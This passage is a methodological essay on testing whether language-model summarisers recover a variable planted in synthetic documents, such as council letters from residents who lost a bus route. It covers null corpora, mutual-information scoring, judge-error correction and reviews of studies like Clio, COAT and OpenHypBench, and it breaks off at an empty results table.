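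The experimenter also has to measure unplanned correlations. For example, the letters from people who lost the bus might be longer or sadder, even though the program drew the tone separately. A summary that divides residents into content and frustrated would then partly match the planted groups, although it had found only sentiment. With 400 letters, a correlation of up to about 0.1 can easily arise by chance, but a larger one needs an explanation. Letters from a null corpus can help show which patterns the generator produces regardless of the planted variable.

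No fixed list of measurements will catch every unrealistic feature of synthetic documents, and individual measurements can mislead. *PreScience* (2026) describes a simulated corpus of scientific papers whose topics lacked the seasonal variation of real research. One measure of how closely the papers' citations clustered together appeared to become more realistic as the simulation went on. But it rose because synthetic papers cited unrelated earlier papers together, and later papers then cited the same combinations.

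When a letter fails a check, the experimenter should generate it again from the same row of the table. Discarding it could bias the corpus, because letters that reveal the bus as the hidden variable come mostly from people who lost it. If the checks removed 40 of the roughly 200 letters from people who lost the bus and none of the others, the planted group would shrink from half of the corpus to 44 per cent and lose its clearest letters.

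None of these checks can rule out that the generator and the summariser share a prior. A summariser may connect a distant playground with a lost bus, where a person might not, because it would have written the same complaint itself. The usual precaution is to use a generator from a different model family. Laban and colleagues didn't fully do this, since they built their collections with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and then tested GPT-4o, among others.

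Using a summariser from a different model family than the generator offers only limited protection against shared habits, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text. A stronger test is to generate the corpus twice from the same rows, using a different model family each time, and give both versions to summarisers from both families. If each summariser finds the bus only in the letters from its own family, its success probably depends on habits it shares with the model that wrote them. If both find it in both versions, that explanation is less likely. A few hundred letters by human writers working from the same prompts would be a better test.

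## How can recovery be told apart from the summariser's defaults?

Suppose the council's letters pass these checks, and the stable summary says that many residents struggle to get around the city. That summary may reflect what half the writers have in common. It may also come from a few separate complaints about distance, or be what the summariser would say by default about letters to any city council. A single run can't separate these explanations, so the experimenter has to vary the letters, the prompt and the chain, and see whether the summary changes.

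A manageable version of the experiment has a core of 240 chains. It uses letters with and without the planted bus route, three summarisers from different model families, and both closed chains and chains with fresh documents. That makes 12 combinations, each with 20 chains of 50 rounds. The other controls change one thing at a time, because running every combination would take thousands of chains. Generating five corpora of each kind and running four chains on each is better than running all 20 on the same 400 letters, because any chance feature of one corpus would affect every chain that starts from it.

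### Changing the letters

In the planted corpus, each paragraph has an 80 per cent chance of coming from the list that matches the writer, which is list A for people who lost the bus and list B for everyone else.

The simplest null corpus contains only complaints from list B, and catches any mention of buses that the summariser or the generator adds.

A stricter null corpus keeps the complaints but removes the correlation between them. The program chooses each paragraph's list by a fair coin toss, so distant playgrounds and second cars come up as often as in the planted corpus but no longer tend to come from the same people. All three paragraphs come from the same list in about 208 of the 400 planted letters, compared with about 100 in this null corpus. If the summaries mention transport equally often for both corpora, the summariser is probably responding to individual complaints and not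 to how they occur together.

Even programs designed to find hidden structure can fail this kind of test. Shi and colleagues compared four topic-modelling programs, and TopicMapping was the most accurate. It found the right number of topics when the planted structure was only moderately strong, but it treated noise as topics when there was almost no structure.

A crossed design makes the planted variable statistically independent of the default categories. The separate coin toss for each writer does this here. Without it, people who lost the bus might have written 75 of the 100 letters about parks and 75 of the 100 about schools, but only 25 of the 100 on each of taxes and noise. Someone who knew only a letter's topic could then guess with 75 per cent accuracy whether its writer had lost the bus.

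A summariser may default to sentiment as well as topic. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, gave two GPT-3 models 16 labelled reviews at a time. In one set, every positive review was about a film and every negative one was about a restaurant, so the labels could have stood for either sentiment or topic. Both models mostly went by sentiment when tested on reviews that broke this pattern, such as positive reviews of restaurants. These are old models, but *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) reports a similar weakness in newer ones. The writers' tone must therefore also be independent of the bus.

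In *Goal-Driven Explainable Clustering via Language Descriptions*, Wang, Shang and Zhong (2023) built a corpus covering every combination of four topics, four writing styles and four languages. A language model wrote 16 texts for each of the 64 combinations. They then had several programs sort the 1,024 texts into four groups, and scored the groups against the division by topic, by style and by language. Random sorting scored 27 per cent.

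| Program | Topic | Language | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5, which groups texts by a numerical representation of their meaning | 96% | 27% | 27% |
| LDA, which uses only word counts | 28% | 83% | 25% |

Each program found one real division and missed the others almost completely. An experimenter who had planted only languages and tested only E5 would have concluded that the corpus was too hard, while one who tested only LDA would have concluded that it was easy. This is a good reason to test several summarisers. The results also show that a summary can be faithful to the documents and still omit the planted variable. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) gives the example of academic abstracts, which one could reasonably group by topic, method or dataset.

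The experimenter should also vary the strength of the planted signal by setting the 80 per cent chance to different values, from 50 per cent, which gives the stricter null corpus, to 100 per cent. If the summariser is using the pattern in the letters, it should mention the bus more often as the signal gets stronger. If it mentions the bus equally often at every strength, the mentions are probably a default. Testing several strengths also guards against giving up on a summariser that only needs a stronger signal.

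The last change to the letters reverses the planted rule, to test whether the summariser reports the connection in the documents or its default one. Each letter now needs a line such as "Nearest bus stop: closed". Without it, the letters never mention the bus, so swapping the two lists would only produce the same kinds of letters with the labels exchanged. Under the original rule, writers whose stop is closed tend to complain about distance. Under the reversed rule, those complaints come mainly from writers whose stop is open. If the summary attributes them to closed stops in both versions, it reflects the summariser's defaults. This tests whether the summariser gets the connection right, but it can't test whether the summariser infers the stop's status, because the letters now state it.

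### Changing the prompt and the chain

Some prompts explicitly request a list of topics. *CAST* (2026), a paper on making text analysis by language models more stable, includes a prompt that instructs the model to group items by topic and usually write three to five bullet points, one for each main topic. A summariser given this prompt would almost certainly list parks, noise, taxes and schools, so its answer would reveal very little about its defaults.

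The experimenter can measure what the prompt contributes by describing the task without showing any letters. The experimenter gives the summariser the usual instructions, tells it that 400 residents have written to their city council, and asks it to predict the summary. The experimenter then runs a closed chain from that prediction. If the result lists the same four topics as the real summary, the real summary's list is weak evidence that the summariser used the letters. If the result also mentions public transport, a vague reference to transport in the real summary would be weak evidence too.

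Small differences in a prompt's wording can affect the output as much as the documents do. Si and colleagues tried to steer two models towards features that the models did not favour. For one model, label words that hinted at the intended feature raised its use by 24 percentage points on average, while adding examples that showed which feature was intended raised it by 21. For the other model, the examples helped slightly more. The prompt for the council's letters should therefore not ask about residents' circumstances or "underlying causes" unless the no-document control uses the same words.

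A direct question is still useful as a separate condition. If the summariser omits the bus under a neutral prompt but mentions it when asked what the writers' circumstances have in common, it could infer the bus but left it out. But asking doesn't always help. When Wang and colleagues told their program which division to look for, it scored 97 per cent on language but only 31 per cent on style, although a version with stronger models reached 45 per cent.

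The experimenter should also start some chains from summaries that the summariser didn't write:

- One lists only the four topics.
- One correctly says that half the writers have lost their bus.
- One makes a false claim, for example that half the writers have just had a baby.

Starting a closed chain from the correct summary tests whether the summariser keeps the bus once it is there. Starting one from the false summary checks this result, because if the baby also survives for 50 rounds, the summariser is copying whatever it reads and the bus's survival is not evidence about the letters. In a chain with fresh documents, a good summariser should remove the baby, add the bus, and reach much the same content from every start. A strong default could also bring every chain to the same summary, so the null corpus needs the same set of starts.

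Comparing closed chains with chains that use fresh documents shows where a summariser loses the bus. If the bus is in the first summary and later disappears only from the closed chains, repeated rewriting removed it, as one would expect from the theory of iterated learning. If it disappears from both, rereading the letters didn't overcome the summariser's defaults or its word limit. If it never appears, repetition isn't the problem. The experimenter therefore has to score every round, starting with the first. Fresh documents also give the summariser up to 50 chances to detect the bus in each chain, so a fair comparison is with 50 separate first summaries of the same letters.

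### When a summary counts as stable

A stopping rule for summaries has to compare the claims that each version makes, not just the characters:

1. After each round, a second reader lists the claims in the summary, ignoring their wording.
2. A chain has settled when no claim has appeared or disappeared for ten rounds in a row. A loop also counts if every version in it makes the same claims.
3. The chain continues to round 50 anyway, and its summary counts as stable only if the claims are still the same at the end. A chain that settles after round 30 runs for another 20 rounds.
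4. Chains that don't settle stay in the results as a separate group.

The second reader may be inconsistent, so the experimenter should have it list the claims in some summaries twice. If the two lists often differ, the experimenter needs a better reader or clearer instructions before relying on the rule.

The additional rounds matter because a slow loss is hard to see. If none of 20 chains drops the bus over ten rounds, that makes 200 rounds without a loss, but a loss rate of 1.5 per cent per round would still be plausible. At that rate, about 47 per cent of the chains would keep the bus for another 50 rounds. Shi and colleagues took a similar precaution when they ran their topic models for ten times as many iterations and got the same results.

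### Sorting the letters from the summary

The answer key lists a yes or no for each of 400 writers, while the summary is prose. To compare them, a second reader sorts the letters using only the summary. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024) use a simple method for this in *Explaining Datasets in Words*. They turn a description such as "discusses the U.S. Election" into a variable by having a language model answer it as a yes-or-no question for every text.

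For the council, the second reader sees the summary and one letter at a time, and assigns each letter to one of the summary's groups. It must not see the whole pile, because a capable reader could then find the pattern without the summary. Repeating the sorting with two other summaries makes the result easier to interpret. A summary that correctly names the bus shows how well this reader can do, and a summary of the null corpus shows how much it can guess.

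Comparing the wording of the summary with the name of the planted variable would be much less reliable. Zhong and colleagues compared their program's descriptions of a set of encyclopedia entries with the correct ones. They rated how similar the wording was from 0 to 1, and used an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match, to measure how well the two descriptions picked out the same texts. "A political figure" and "politics" got 0.5 for wording and 0.96 for F1. "Music" and "artist" also got 0.5 for wording, but only 0.37 for F1.

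An accurate sort doesn't show that the summary names the bus, so the experimenter should report separately whether it names the lost bus, refers to transport in general, or makes a wrong claim about transport, such as that people want cheaper fares.

The wrong claims need their own category because finding the right subject is often easier than describing it correctly. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) describes a test with 351 mechanisms planted in data tables. The best program missed 172 of them, but in 119 of those cases it found a relevant variable and described its effect wrongly. The researchers also measured how many of each program's proposals were correct. A test of summaries needs this measurement too, since a summary that lists 20 possible causes could include the bus by luck.

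### Measuring the match

Mutual information measures how much the summary's groups reveal about the planted variable. Let p(g,b) be the share of letters in group g whose writers have bus status b, and let p(g) and p(b) be the overall shares of that group and that status. Then

I = Σ p(g,b) log₂ [p(g,b) / (p(g) p(b))]

where the sum covers every combination of group and status. The score is 0 if the groups are unrelated to the bus. It can't exceed the entropy of the planted variable, which is 1 bit when half the writers lost the bus.

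Suppose exactly 200 writers lost the bus, 50 on each topic, and the second reader sorts the letters like this:

| | Lost the bus | Kept the bus |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 150 | 50 |
| Group 2 | 50 | 150 |

Each large cell contains 0.375 of the letters, compared with 0.25 if the groups were unrelated to the bus, so it contributes 0.375 × log₂ 1.5 = 0.219 bits. Each small cell contributes 0.125 × log₂ 0.5 = −0.125 bits. The total is

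I = 2 × 0.219 − 2 × 0.125 = 0.19 bits

The groups classify three quarters of the letters correctly, but provide only 19 per cent of the information needed to identify everyone who lost the bus.

If the same groups each have 50 letters on each topic, they carry 0 of a possible 2 bits about topic, because every combination contains exactly the share expected by chance. For a summary that lists the four topics, a perfect sort gives the opposite result, with 2 bits about topic and 0 about the bus. This contrast depends on the crossed design. In the earlier example, where most of the letters about parks and schools came from people who had lost the bus, the list of topics would also have scored 0.19 bits for the bus.

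A score of 0.19 is better than it looks because the letters are ambiguous. The table shows the highest score a yes-or-no sort could achieve at each strength of the planted signal.

| Chance that a paragraph comes from the expected list | Highest possible accuracy | Information about the bus |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| 60% | 65% | 0.06 bits |
| 70% | 78% | 0.25 bits |
| 80% | 90% | 0.52 bits |
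| 90% | 97% | 0.82 bits |
| 100% | 100% | 1 bit |

At the usual strength of 80 per cent, the sort therefore achieves over a third of what is possible.

Mutual information doesn't depend on what the groups are called, so a summary can describe "people who feel cut off" and still get full credit. For the same reason, the score doesn't change if a summary swaps the groups. A summary that wrongly says group 2 lost the bus still scores 0.19 bits, so the experimenter has to check the direction separately.

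A summary may also merge categories. When Wang and colleagues' program sorted encyclopedia entries, it combined animals and plants into "biology". Their scoring matched each group to only one correct category, so it paired "biology" with plants, for a score of 73 per cent, which left animals paired with "lakes", for a score of 3 per cent. Mutual information gives partial credit for a merger. If the council's summary combines parks with schools and taxes with noise, sorting the documents perfectly into those two groups still gives 1 of the 2 bits about topic.

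Splitting is harder to score fairly. Mutual information, I, is usually normalised with Shi and colleagues' formula, 2I/(H + H′), where H is the entropy of the planted variable and H′ is the entropy of the summary's groups. It can also be divided by H alone. The table compares the two methods for letters that identify the bus perfectly.

| Groups in the summary | I | 2I/(H + H′) | I/H |
|---|---|---|---|
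| Lost the bus, kept the bus | 1 bit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same, with one group split in half | 1 bit | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Eight groups, one for each combination of topic and bus | 1 bit | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| A separate group for every letter | 1 bit | 0.21 | 1.00 |

The usual formula for normalised mutual information halves the score of a summary that reports both the topics and the bus, which seems wrong for this test. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, recommend dividing by the entropy of the correct answer alone, so that the score reflects only how much information the groups give about that answer.

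The last row shows why that isn't enough. Putting every letter in its own group reveals nothing about the bus, but it gets the maximum score because the formula treats each group's bus status as known. Jerdee and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the information needed to describe the table of counts. The council could more simply shuffle the bus labels among the letters 1,000 times, calculate the average score, and subtract it from both the actual score and the maximum before dividing. The average from shuffling is only about 0.002 bits with two equal groups and about 0.075 bits with 40 groups of ten letters. With 400 groups it is the full 1 bit, so subtracting it leaves nothing to measure.

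### Mistakes by automated judges

With thousands of summaries to score, the second reader will usually be a language model. When it sorts letters, its mistakes tend to make recovery look weaker than it is. At 80 per cent strength, a perfect sort gives 0.52 bits of information about the bus, but this falls to 0.31 bits if the model puts one letter in ten on the wrong side at random.

Mistakes about whether a summary names the bus can work in either direction. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a judge by two probabilities. Here, q₁ is the chance that it recognises a summary that names the bus, and q₀ is the chance that it correctly rejects one that doesn't. If a share θ of the summaries really name the bus, the judge will on average report a share

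p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀)

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, the judge would report the bus in 30 per cent of summaries even if none of them named it. Rearranging the formula gives the correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

If the same judge reports the bus in 48 per cent of summaries of the planted corpus, the corrected figure is 30 per cent. Estimating q₀ and q₁ requires summaries that people have also judged. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, with these error rates and 30 per cent of answers marked positive, a 95 per cent confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points requires about 200 human-judged answers, even with an unlimited number of other answers.

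The correction can fail if the judge makes different mistakes on different corpora. Summaries of the planted letters may contain more about distance, and a judge looking for a bus may wrongly infer one from that. Suppose no summary names the bus, but q₀ is 0.7 for the null corpus and 0.5 for the planted one. The judge would report the bus in 30 per cent of the null summaries and 50 per cent of the planted ones. Correcting both figures with the null corpus's error rates would suggest that a third of the planted summaries named the bus.

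The error can also hide a real difference. In an example from *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), a judge is three percentage points less likely to recognise good answers from an improved system than from the old one, so a true gain of 2 points appears as a loss of 0.25 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against assuming that one set of error rates applies to every model. For the council, people should judge a sample of summaries from each corpus and each summariser, without knowing which is which.

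Consistency cannot replace these human judgements, because a judge could read "bus" into every mention of a long walk and give the same answer each time. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) argues that questions about the judge itself require correct labels or varied wordings of its instructions. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) suggests a further check: making small edits to what the judge reads. Changing "lost their bus" to "no longer have a bus" should not change the verdict, but changing it to "dislike their bus" should reverse it. High agreement with existing labels can also be misleading. Across five public sets of labels, rules that used only surface features reproduced 55 to 67 per cent of the verdicts.

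### Reading the results

The table assumes the usual 80 per cent strength, so the highest possible score for the bus is about 0.52 bits. It also assumes that the scores already allow for chance and the judge's mistakes.

| Result | Bus | Topic | Most likely reading | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted variable only | Well above 0 | Near 0 | The summariser found what the writers share and did not fall back on topics | The bus is absent from summaries of both null corpora and from the no-document summary |
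| Topics only | Near 0 | Near 2 bits | The summariser used its default categories, which happen to be true of the letters | Whether the first summary mentioned the bus, and whether a direct question or a stronger signal brings it out |
| Both | Well above 0 | Near 2 bits | The summariser found the bus and had room for it alongside its defaults | The bus score rises with the strength of the signal |
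| Recovery that fades over rounds | Above 0 at first, then near 0 | Often steady or rising | The summariser can find the bus but does not keep it | Whether fresh documents or a longer word limit preserve it |
| The bus named equally often with and without planting | Near 0 for the null corpora | Any | The summariser expects transport problems, or is responding to individual complaints | Which of the two null corpora produces the mentions |
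| Different results from different starting summaries | Varies | Varies | The chain preserves its starting text | Whether the false claim about babies survives too |

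## Do language models recover planted structure when nothing pulls against it?

As of October 2026, no published experiment seems to have repeatedly summarised a planted corpus until the summary stopped changing. Some recent projects cover part of the procedure.

*ReadingMachine* (2026) comes close to testing repeated summarisation. It describes a system that extracts individual insights from a large set of documents, groups them into themes and summarises each theme. The system then looks for insights that no summary mentions ("orphans") and makes another pass. The number of orphans stayed high and rose over the passes. Each pass rewrites the summaries from scratch, so an insight that one pass restores can drop out in the next. Some orphans may be false alarms because the check is deliberately strict, but *ReadingMachine* also suggests that the amount and variety of material pushed the model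 towards increasingly abstract summaries.

So a chain with fresh documents won't necessarily accumulate content. The orphan count is also a limited check, because it excludes any pattern that the system never extracted as an insight.

*MaxIM* (2026) trains a model to update a summary as new material arrives, keeping whatever helps predict a later outcome. The paper warns that this goal alone allows the model to invent plausible text that fits the outcome. For the resident who complains about a distant playground, "she has no car" might predict her next complaint as well as "she lost her bus" does, although only one is true. *MaxIM* therefore also rewards the model for a summary that shares a lot of information with the material it has just read. But that material includes the previous summary, so an early invention could still persist.

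Other experiments have tested whether language models can find planted structure, though without repeated summarising. The planted structure was mostly what a model would predict anyway.

### Sorting conversations by topic

Anthropic built a system called Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) to learn what people use its Claude models for without having staff read their conversations. A model first summarises each conversation by answering a question, such as what the user wants done. A program then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. The system gathers these groups into broader ones, until thousands of groups fall under a few dozen headings.

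This resembles the start of a closed chain, because the later stages mostly use text produced by earlier ones. But Clio stops after a few stages, whether or not another would change anything, and it produces a tree of headings instead of a single text. To protect privacy, it also discards groups with too few people, so it will miss rare patterns.

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues wrote 20 broad categories by hand, such as financial planning and theological questions. A version of Claude without the usual training to refuse requests proposed narrower subjects within each category. Claude then wrote users' requests on those subjects, with a random length, tone and language, and continued each conversation as if it were answering a real person. This produced 19,476 conversations in 15 languages.

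Clio placed 94 per cent of the synthetic conversations in the right category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. Accuracy varied little by language, from 93 per cent in Georgian to 95 per cent in English. It fell to 84 per cent on a second set of conversations, which covered harmful subjects. The Clio paper attributes the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness when writing and sorting the conversations, and partly to overlapping categories such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice.

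Clio summarised and grouped the conversations on its own, but the 94 per cent figure depends on the researchers then giving it the 20 correct categories and having it choose one for each group. The test therefore shows that Clio's summaries keep enough information to sort conversations by topic once someone supplies the topics.

Tamkin and colleagues also ran Clio without the list, which is closer to what a summariser has to do, but they compared the results only by inspection. Most conversations about software development ended up under a matching heading, but many about geopolitics were placed under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". The researchers call this grouping valid but suboptimal, which seems too favourable an assessment.

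As with the list of four topics in the council example, even a perfect list of topics would be weak evidence that Clio had discovered them. Suppose a language model lists software for 99 per cent of collections of chatbot conversations that contain a lot of it and for 90 per cent of those that don't. Seeing software on the list then multiplies the odds that the collection contains a lot of it by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. Suppose the same model also mentions a lost bus route in half its summaries of letters that have one planted and in 1 per cent of its summaries of letters that don't. A mention of the bus route then multiplies the odds that one was planted by 50. The mention of the bus route is much stronger evidence, even though the model misses half the planted routes and rarely misses software.

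This objection applies to the list of categories, not to the sorting. Nobody can sort 19,476 conversations without reading them, so Clio's summaries must contain information about each one. But someone who wrote 20 sensible headings before seeing any conversations, then gave them to a competent sorter, might well get a similar score.

The same conversations could support a harder test of whether Clio recovers tone. The published accuracy figures are for topic. Tone was random, so it is a planted variable that should be independent of topic, as in a crossed design. Someone could run Clio with a neutral question and check whether any of its headings mention tone. Clio also accepts questions such as "What is the user's prompting style?", but these would tell it what to look for.

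Clio's summaries are already somewhat selective in the first round. Human reviewers checked 200 real conversations and judged 96 per cent of the summaries accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations about several subjects sometimes omitted requests, typically focusing on the more harmful ones.

### Naming what matters about an apple

Naming the hidden variables is harder without a list. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering and Reasoning of Causality in the Hidden World*, gave language models this task using 200 reviews of apples by imaginary food critics. The test comes from an earlier version of the work, a 2024 conference paper. For each review, the researchers first generated a score and the values of six variables, then had GPT-4 write text to match. A taste value of 1 meant the apple was sweet, −1 meant it was sour, and 0 meant the critic didn't care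 about taste.

Size, aroma and taste affect the score. The score and nutritional value both affect the apple's market potential. These five variables form the score's Markov blanket, the smallest set that, once known, makes everything else uninformative about the score. This is similar to the mediation condition for natural latents, with the score as one part of the data and the review as the other. The sixth variable, juiciness, is related to the others but adds no information about the score once they are known.

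The researchers' method, COAT, works in rounds:

1. A language model reads a few reviews, sorted by score, and proposes variables that might distinguish the groups. It also writes rules for coding each variable as −1, 0 or 1.
2. A second model applies the rules to all 200 reviews.
3. A statistical program keeps the variables that still help to predict the score when the others are known.
4. The method selects the reviews whose scores these variables explain worst, and the first model reads those next.

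COAT stops when the list of variables no longer changes or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds. In this respect it is closer to the full experiment than Clio is, because it searches for a stable answer about a planted corpus. Its answer is a list, though, and a statistical test determines which variables stay on it.

Liu and colleagues tested ten models and included a control called META, in which the model is told what the task is about but sees no reviews. Between 29 and 59 per cent of META's proposals were among the five correct variables, depending on the model. When the models read some reviews once, the share rose to between 74 and 93 per cent, and with COAT it was between 83 and 100 per cent. The models could guess a fair number of the variables without reading any reviews because size and taste are obvious things to mention about an apple.

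*Revealing Multimodal Causality with Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how many of the planted variables each method missed, which the percentages above don't show. It used a version with both pictures and reviews. An image generator drew 200 apples that varied in colour, size and defects, and Gemini 2.0 wrote reviews that covered five other variables, including taste and aroma. The researchers compared META and COAT with their own method, MLLM-CD, using four models. The table shows the averages.

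| Method | Material it uses | Planted variables found | Proposals that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| META | A description of the task | 50% | 56% |
| COAT | Pictures and reviews | 39% | 91% |
| MLLM-CD | Pictures and reviews, in contrasting pairs | 86% | 92% |

META found half the variables without seeing any reviews. COAT matched it with one of the four models and found fewer variables with the other three. COAT's advantage was that it proposed few variables that weren't there. On average, it made about four proposals and nearly all were right, while META made about eight and half were right.

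The comparison is a little unfair to COAT. Liu and colleagues designed it to find only the variables in the score's Markov blanket. Li and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method, adapted it to work on pictures and look for the full set of variables. The percentages also appear to count the score as one of nine variables, although every method already had it.

None of this affects the result for META, which matters more for a test of summaries. A stable summary of these reviews that mentioned size, colour and taste would be weak evidence of recovery, because the summariser could have written it without reading them. Li and colleagues saw the same thing with 60 real cases of lung cancer, where smoking is an easy and correct guess. META found 60 per cent of the variables and COAT found 45 per cent.

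Both versions are easier than the council's letters in two ways. The reviews probably state most of the planted values fairly openly, since the generator was instructed to describe them, whereas no letter mentions the bus. The models are also given the outcome to explain, as if each of the council's letters came with a satisfaction score and the task were to find what accounts for it.

Selecting variables by whether they predict an outcome can also exclude real patterns. If losing the bus changed what people complained about but not how satisfied they were, COAT would correctly drop the bus, though a summariser should keep it. Even a variable that affects the score may fail the statistical test. Liu and colleagues' formula for the required sample size assumes normally distributed data. With 200 reviews and four other variables already on the list, a new variable needs a correlation of about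 0.2 with the score, after allowing for the others, to have an 80 per cent chance of passing.

### Planted causes in realistic tables

OpenHypBench, from *Searching for What Matters*, is a newer and more demanding test with 351 planted mechanisms. Its 15 tables use the column names and marginal distributions (how common each value is within a single column) of real datasets on health, finance, education, shopping and the census, but the relationships between the columns are new.

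Claude Opus 4.8 proposed these relationships from the column names after being told to make them plausible. Code then generated between one and ten million rows for each table. A program has to make claims such as "customers who last bought something more than 47 days ago are six percentage points more likely to leave." The tables also contain decoy columns, which correlate with a real cause but don't affect the outcome.

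Each program receives a table and an outcome, such as whether a customer leaves, and has to propose mechanisms that affect the outcome. The researchers test a proposal by changing the relevant variable in the hidden model and generating new rows. To be correct, the claimed effect normally has to be within 10 per cent of the actual effect.

All four programs in the table used Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the table is useful for comparing methods but provides little evidence about how other models would do. The F1 score in the last column combines the first two columns.

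| Method | Proposals that were correct | Planted mechanisms found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that can't run code | 18% | 33% | 0.24 |
| ReAct, which alternates reasoning and code | 9% | 16% | 0.11 |
| Claude Code, a general coding agent | 31% | 39% | 0.35 |
| HypAgent, the researchers' own method | 47% | 51% | 0.49 |

Three statistical methods that use no language model found between 0 and 5 per cent of the mechanisms.

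The model without code did surprisingly well, given that it saw only the column names, a summary of each column and 1,000 rows. If half of those rows were customers past the 47-day mark and a fifth of all customers left, an estimate of the six-point difference from those rows would have a margin of error of about five points either way, while the test allows an error of only 0.6 points. Larger effects would be easier to estimate, and some guesses will be lucky. But Opus 4.8 had also proposed an expected size for each effect, so a related model could have guessed similar causes and sizes.

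A control like META would help settle this by giving the model only the column names and the outcome. None of the eight methods compared with HypAgent worked that way. Shared expectations are a greater risk than usual here because Claude models proposed the mechanisms, searched for them and made the final decision on whether a proposal matched.

There is some evidence that HypAgent at least used the data. In a separate set of runs, its F1 score rose from 0.44 with 10,000 rows to 0.61 with 10 million, as expected if it was responding to patterns in the tables. Most of the other methods stayed level or got worse. This is weaker evidence against the model without code, which reads 1,000 rows however long the table is.

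The stronger methods recovered between 58 and 84 per cent of the mechanisms that combined several columns, for example as a ratio, but did much worse on thresholds and on effects limited to one group of people. This difference may reflect guessing from column names, since a model could easily guess that the ratio of debt to income matters, but not that something changes at 47 days. The same pattern would also appear without any guessing, because thresholds and effects in small groups are harder to estimate from data.

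OpenHypBench differs from summarising mainly because every variable in a planted mechanism is already a named column or a combination of such columns. In the council example, this would mean giving the summariser a column headed "lost bus route" along with 60 others. A summariser working from the letters has to come up with that variable itself, but it only has to identify the connection, not measure it to within 10 per cent. An OpenHypBench score is therefore not a good predictor of how often a summary would include the lost bus route.

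### Rounds that look for what is missing

COAT and HypAgent both work in rounds, and each round searches for what the earlier ones failed to explain. In a closed chain of summaries, each round instead starts from what the previous round kept.

Liu and colleagues show why this difference can change where the process ends. Suppose the model has a probability p of proposing a useful variable in any round, and each useful variable removes at least a share C of the information about the score that the list still lacks. After k useful rounds, at most (1 − C)ᵏ of that information is still missing. About pt of the first t rounds will be useful, and the researchers' bound allows for bad luck. With roughly 95 per cent probability, the share still missing is at most

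(1 − C)^(pt − 1.64√(p(1 − p)t))

If p is 0.5 and C is 0.3, this guarantees that at most 42 per cent is missing after ten rounds and at most 0.5 per cent after 40. Repetition therefore moves the list towards the documents, whereas in the simplest model of iterated learning it moves each learner towards the prior.

The guarantee requires p to stay above zero as long as anything is missing. A model that would never propose a lost bus fails this condition, which is the same problem as a prior of zero. The second model also has to code the reviews accurately, or the statistical test will use the wrong values.

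The choice of samples in each round also matters. MLLM-CD shows the model pairs of apples or reviews that differ as much as possible, along with pairs whose pictures and reviews seem not to match. With Gemini 2.0, this method found 89 per cent of the variables. When Li and colleagues replaced the pairs with a random sample, it found 60 per cent, no better than the 63 per cent that META found with the same model and no samples. The random sample did reduce wrong guesses, with 94 per cent of the proposals correct, compared with 71 per cent for META.

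HypAgent instead fits a statistical model to the variables in each mechanism it accepts and subtracts the part of the outcome they explain. It then proposes six new directions, checks which one accounts for most of what remains, and examines that one in detail. Without the subtraction step, it found 39 per cent of the mechanisms instead of 51 per cent and proposed 69 per cent more duplicates, because it kept returning to the strongest effects.

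Topics could dominate the council's letters in the same way. After a first summary that lists parks, noise, taxes and schools, the experimenter could instruct the summariser to compare pairs of very different letters about parks and describe how else they differ. The contrast between a distant playground and an overflowing bin would be hard to miss. The instruction would also make the summariser more likely to report a second pattern where there is none, so the experimenter would have to use it on the null corpora too.

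Liu and colleagues also suggest a way to check that a list is stable without running more rounds. They draw 16 random samples, each half the size of the dataset, and keep a variable only if it passes the statistical test in at least 80 per cent of them. This guards against chance patterns in the data, but every sample reuses the variables that the model has already proposed. A variable that the model tends to propose regardless of the documents will pass every time if it happens to fit the data. Testing whether the proposals are stable would require giving the model a different half of the documents and having it start again.

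## What happens when the planted variable conflicts with what the model expects?

If a planted variable contradicts what a model expects, the model can't guess the right answer and has to read the documents to find it. The most direct test of this uses imaginary colleges, some of which admit students because they got an F in maths.

*HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025; a different team from COAT's) gives language models examples with known outcomes, such as lists of students and whether each was admitted, and asks for the rule behind them. The researchers choose the features z and the rule f that determines the outcome, y = f(z). The model sees a description of each case and its outcome, and has to work out which features matter and how.

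### Planting a rule and scoring the answer

The most elaborate datasets contain posts by imaginary voters. A language model generates the possible votes, several kinds of phrase (such as a policy stance), a few phrases of each kind, and templates with gaps. A program fills the gaps with every combination of phrases, which gives 2,500 posts in the researchers' example. It also gives each phrase a random weight for each vote, adds up the weights in a post, and assigns the post the vote with the highest total. Since the weights are random, praising gun rights could make an imaginary voter more likely to vote Democrat.

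The college admission datasets are simpler. Each student is a list of attributes, such as grades and publications, and a decision tree determines who gets in. The tree's depth is the maximum number of tests it applies to a student. The model can read the attributes directly, unlike the lost bus route, and only the rule is hidden.

The score has two parts:

discovery rate = share of the true features found × average correctness of the stated relations

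A judge model, GPT-4o, rates each relation from 0 to 1. Suppose five features determine admission and a model mentions four of them, whose relations the judge rates 1, 1, 0.5 and 0. The model has found 80 per cent of the features, and its relations average 62.5 per cent, so its discovery rate is the product, 50 per cent. Wrong rules about other features do not lower this rate.

The table gives averages for four models over all the synthetic datasets. The discovery rates differ slightly from the product of the other two columns because the researchers multiplied before averaging.

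| Method | Features found | Relations correct | Discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
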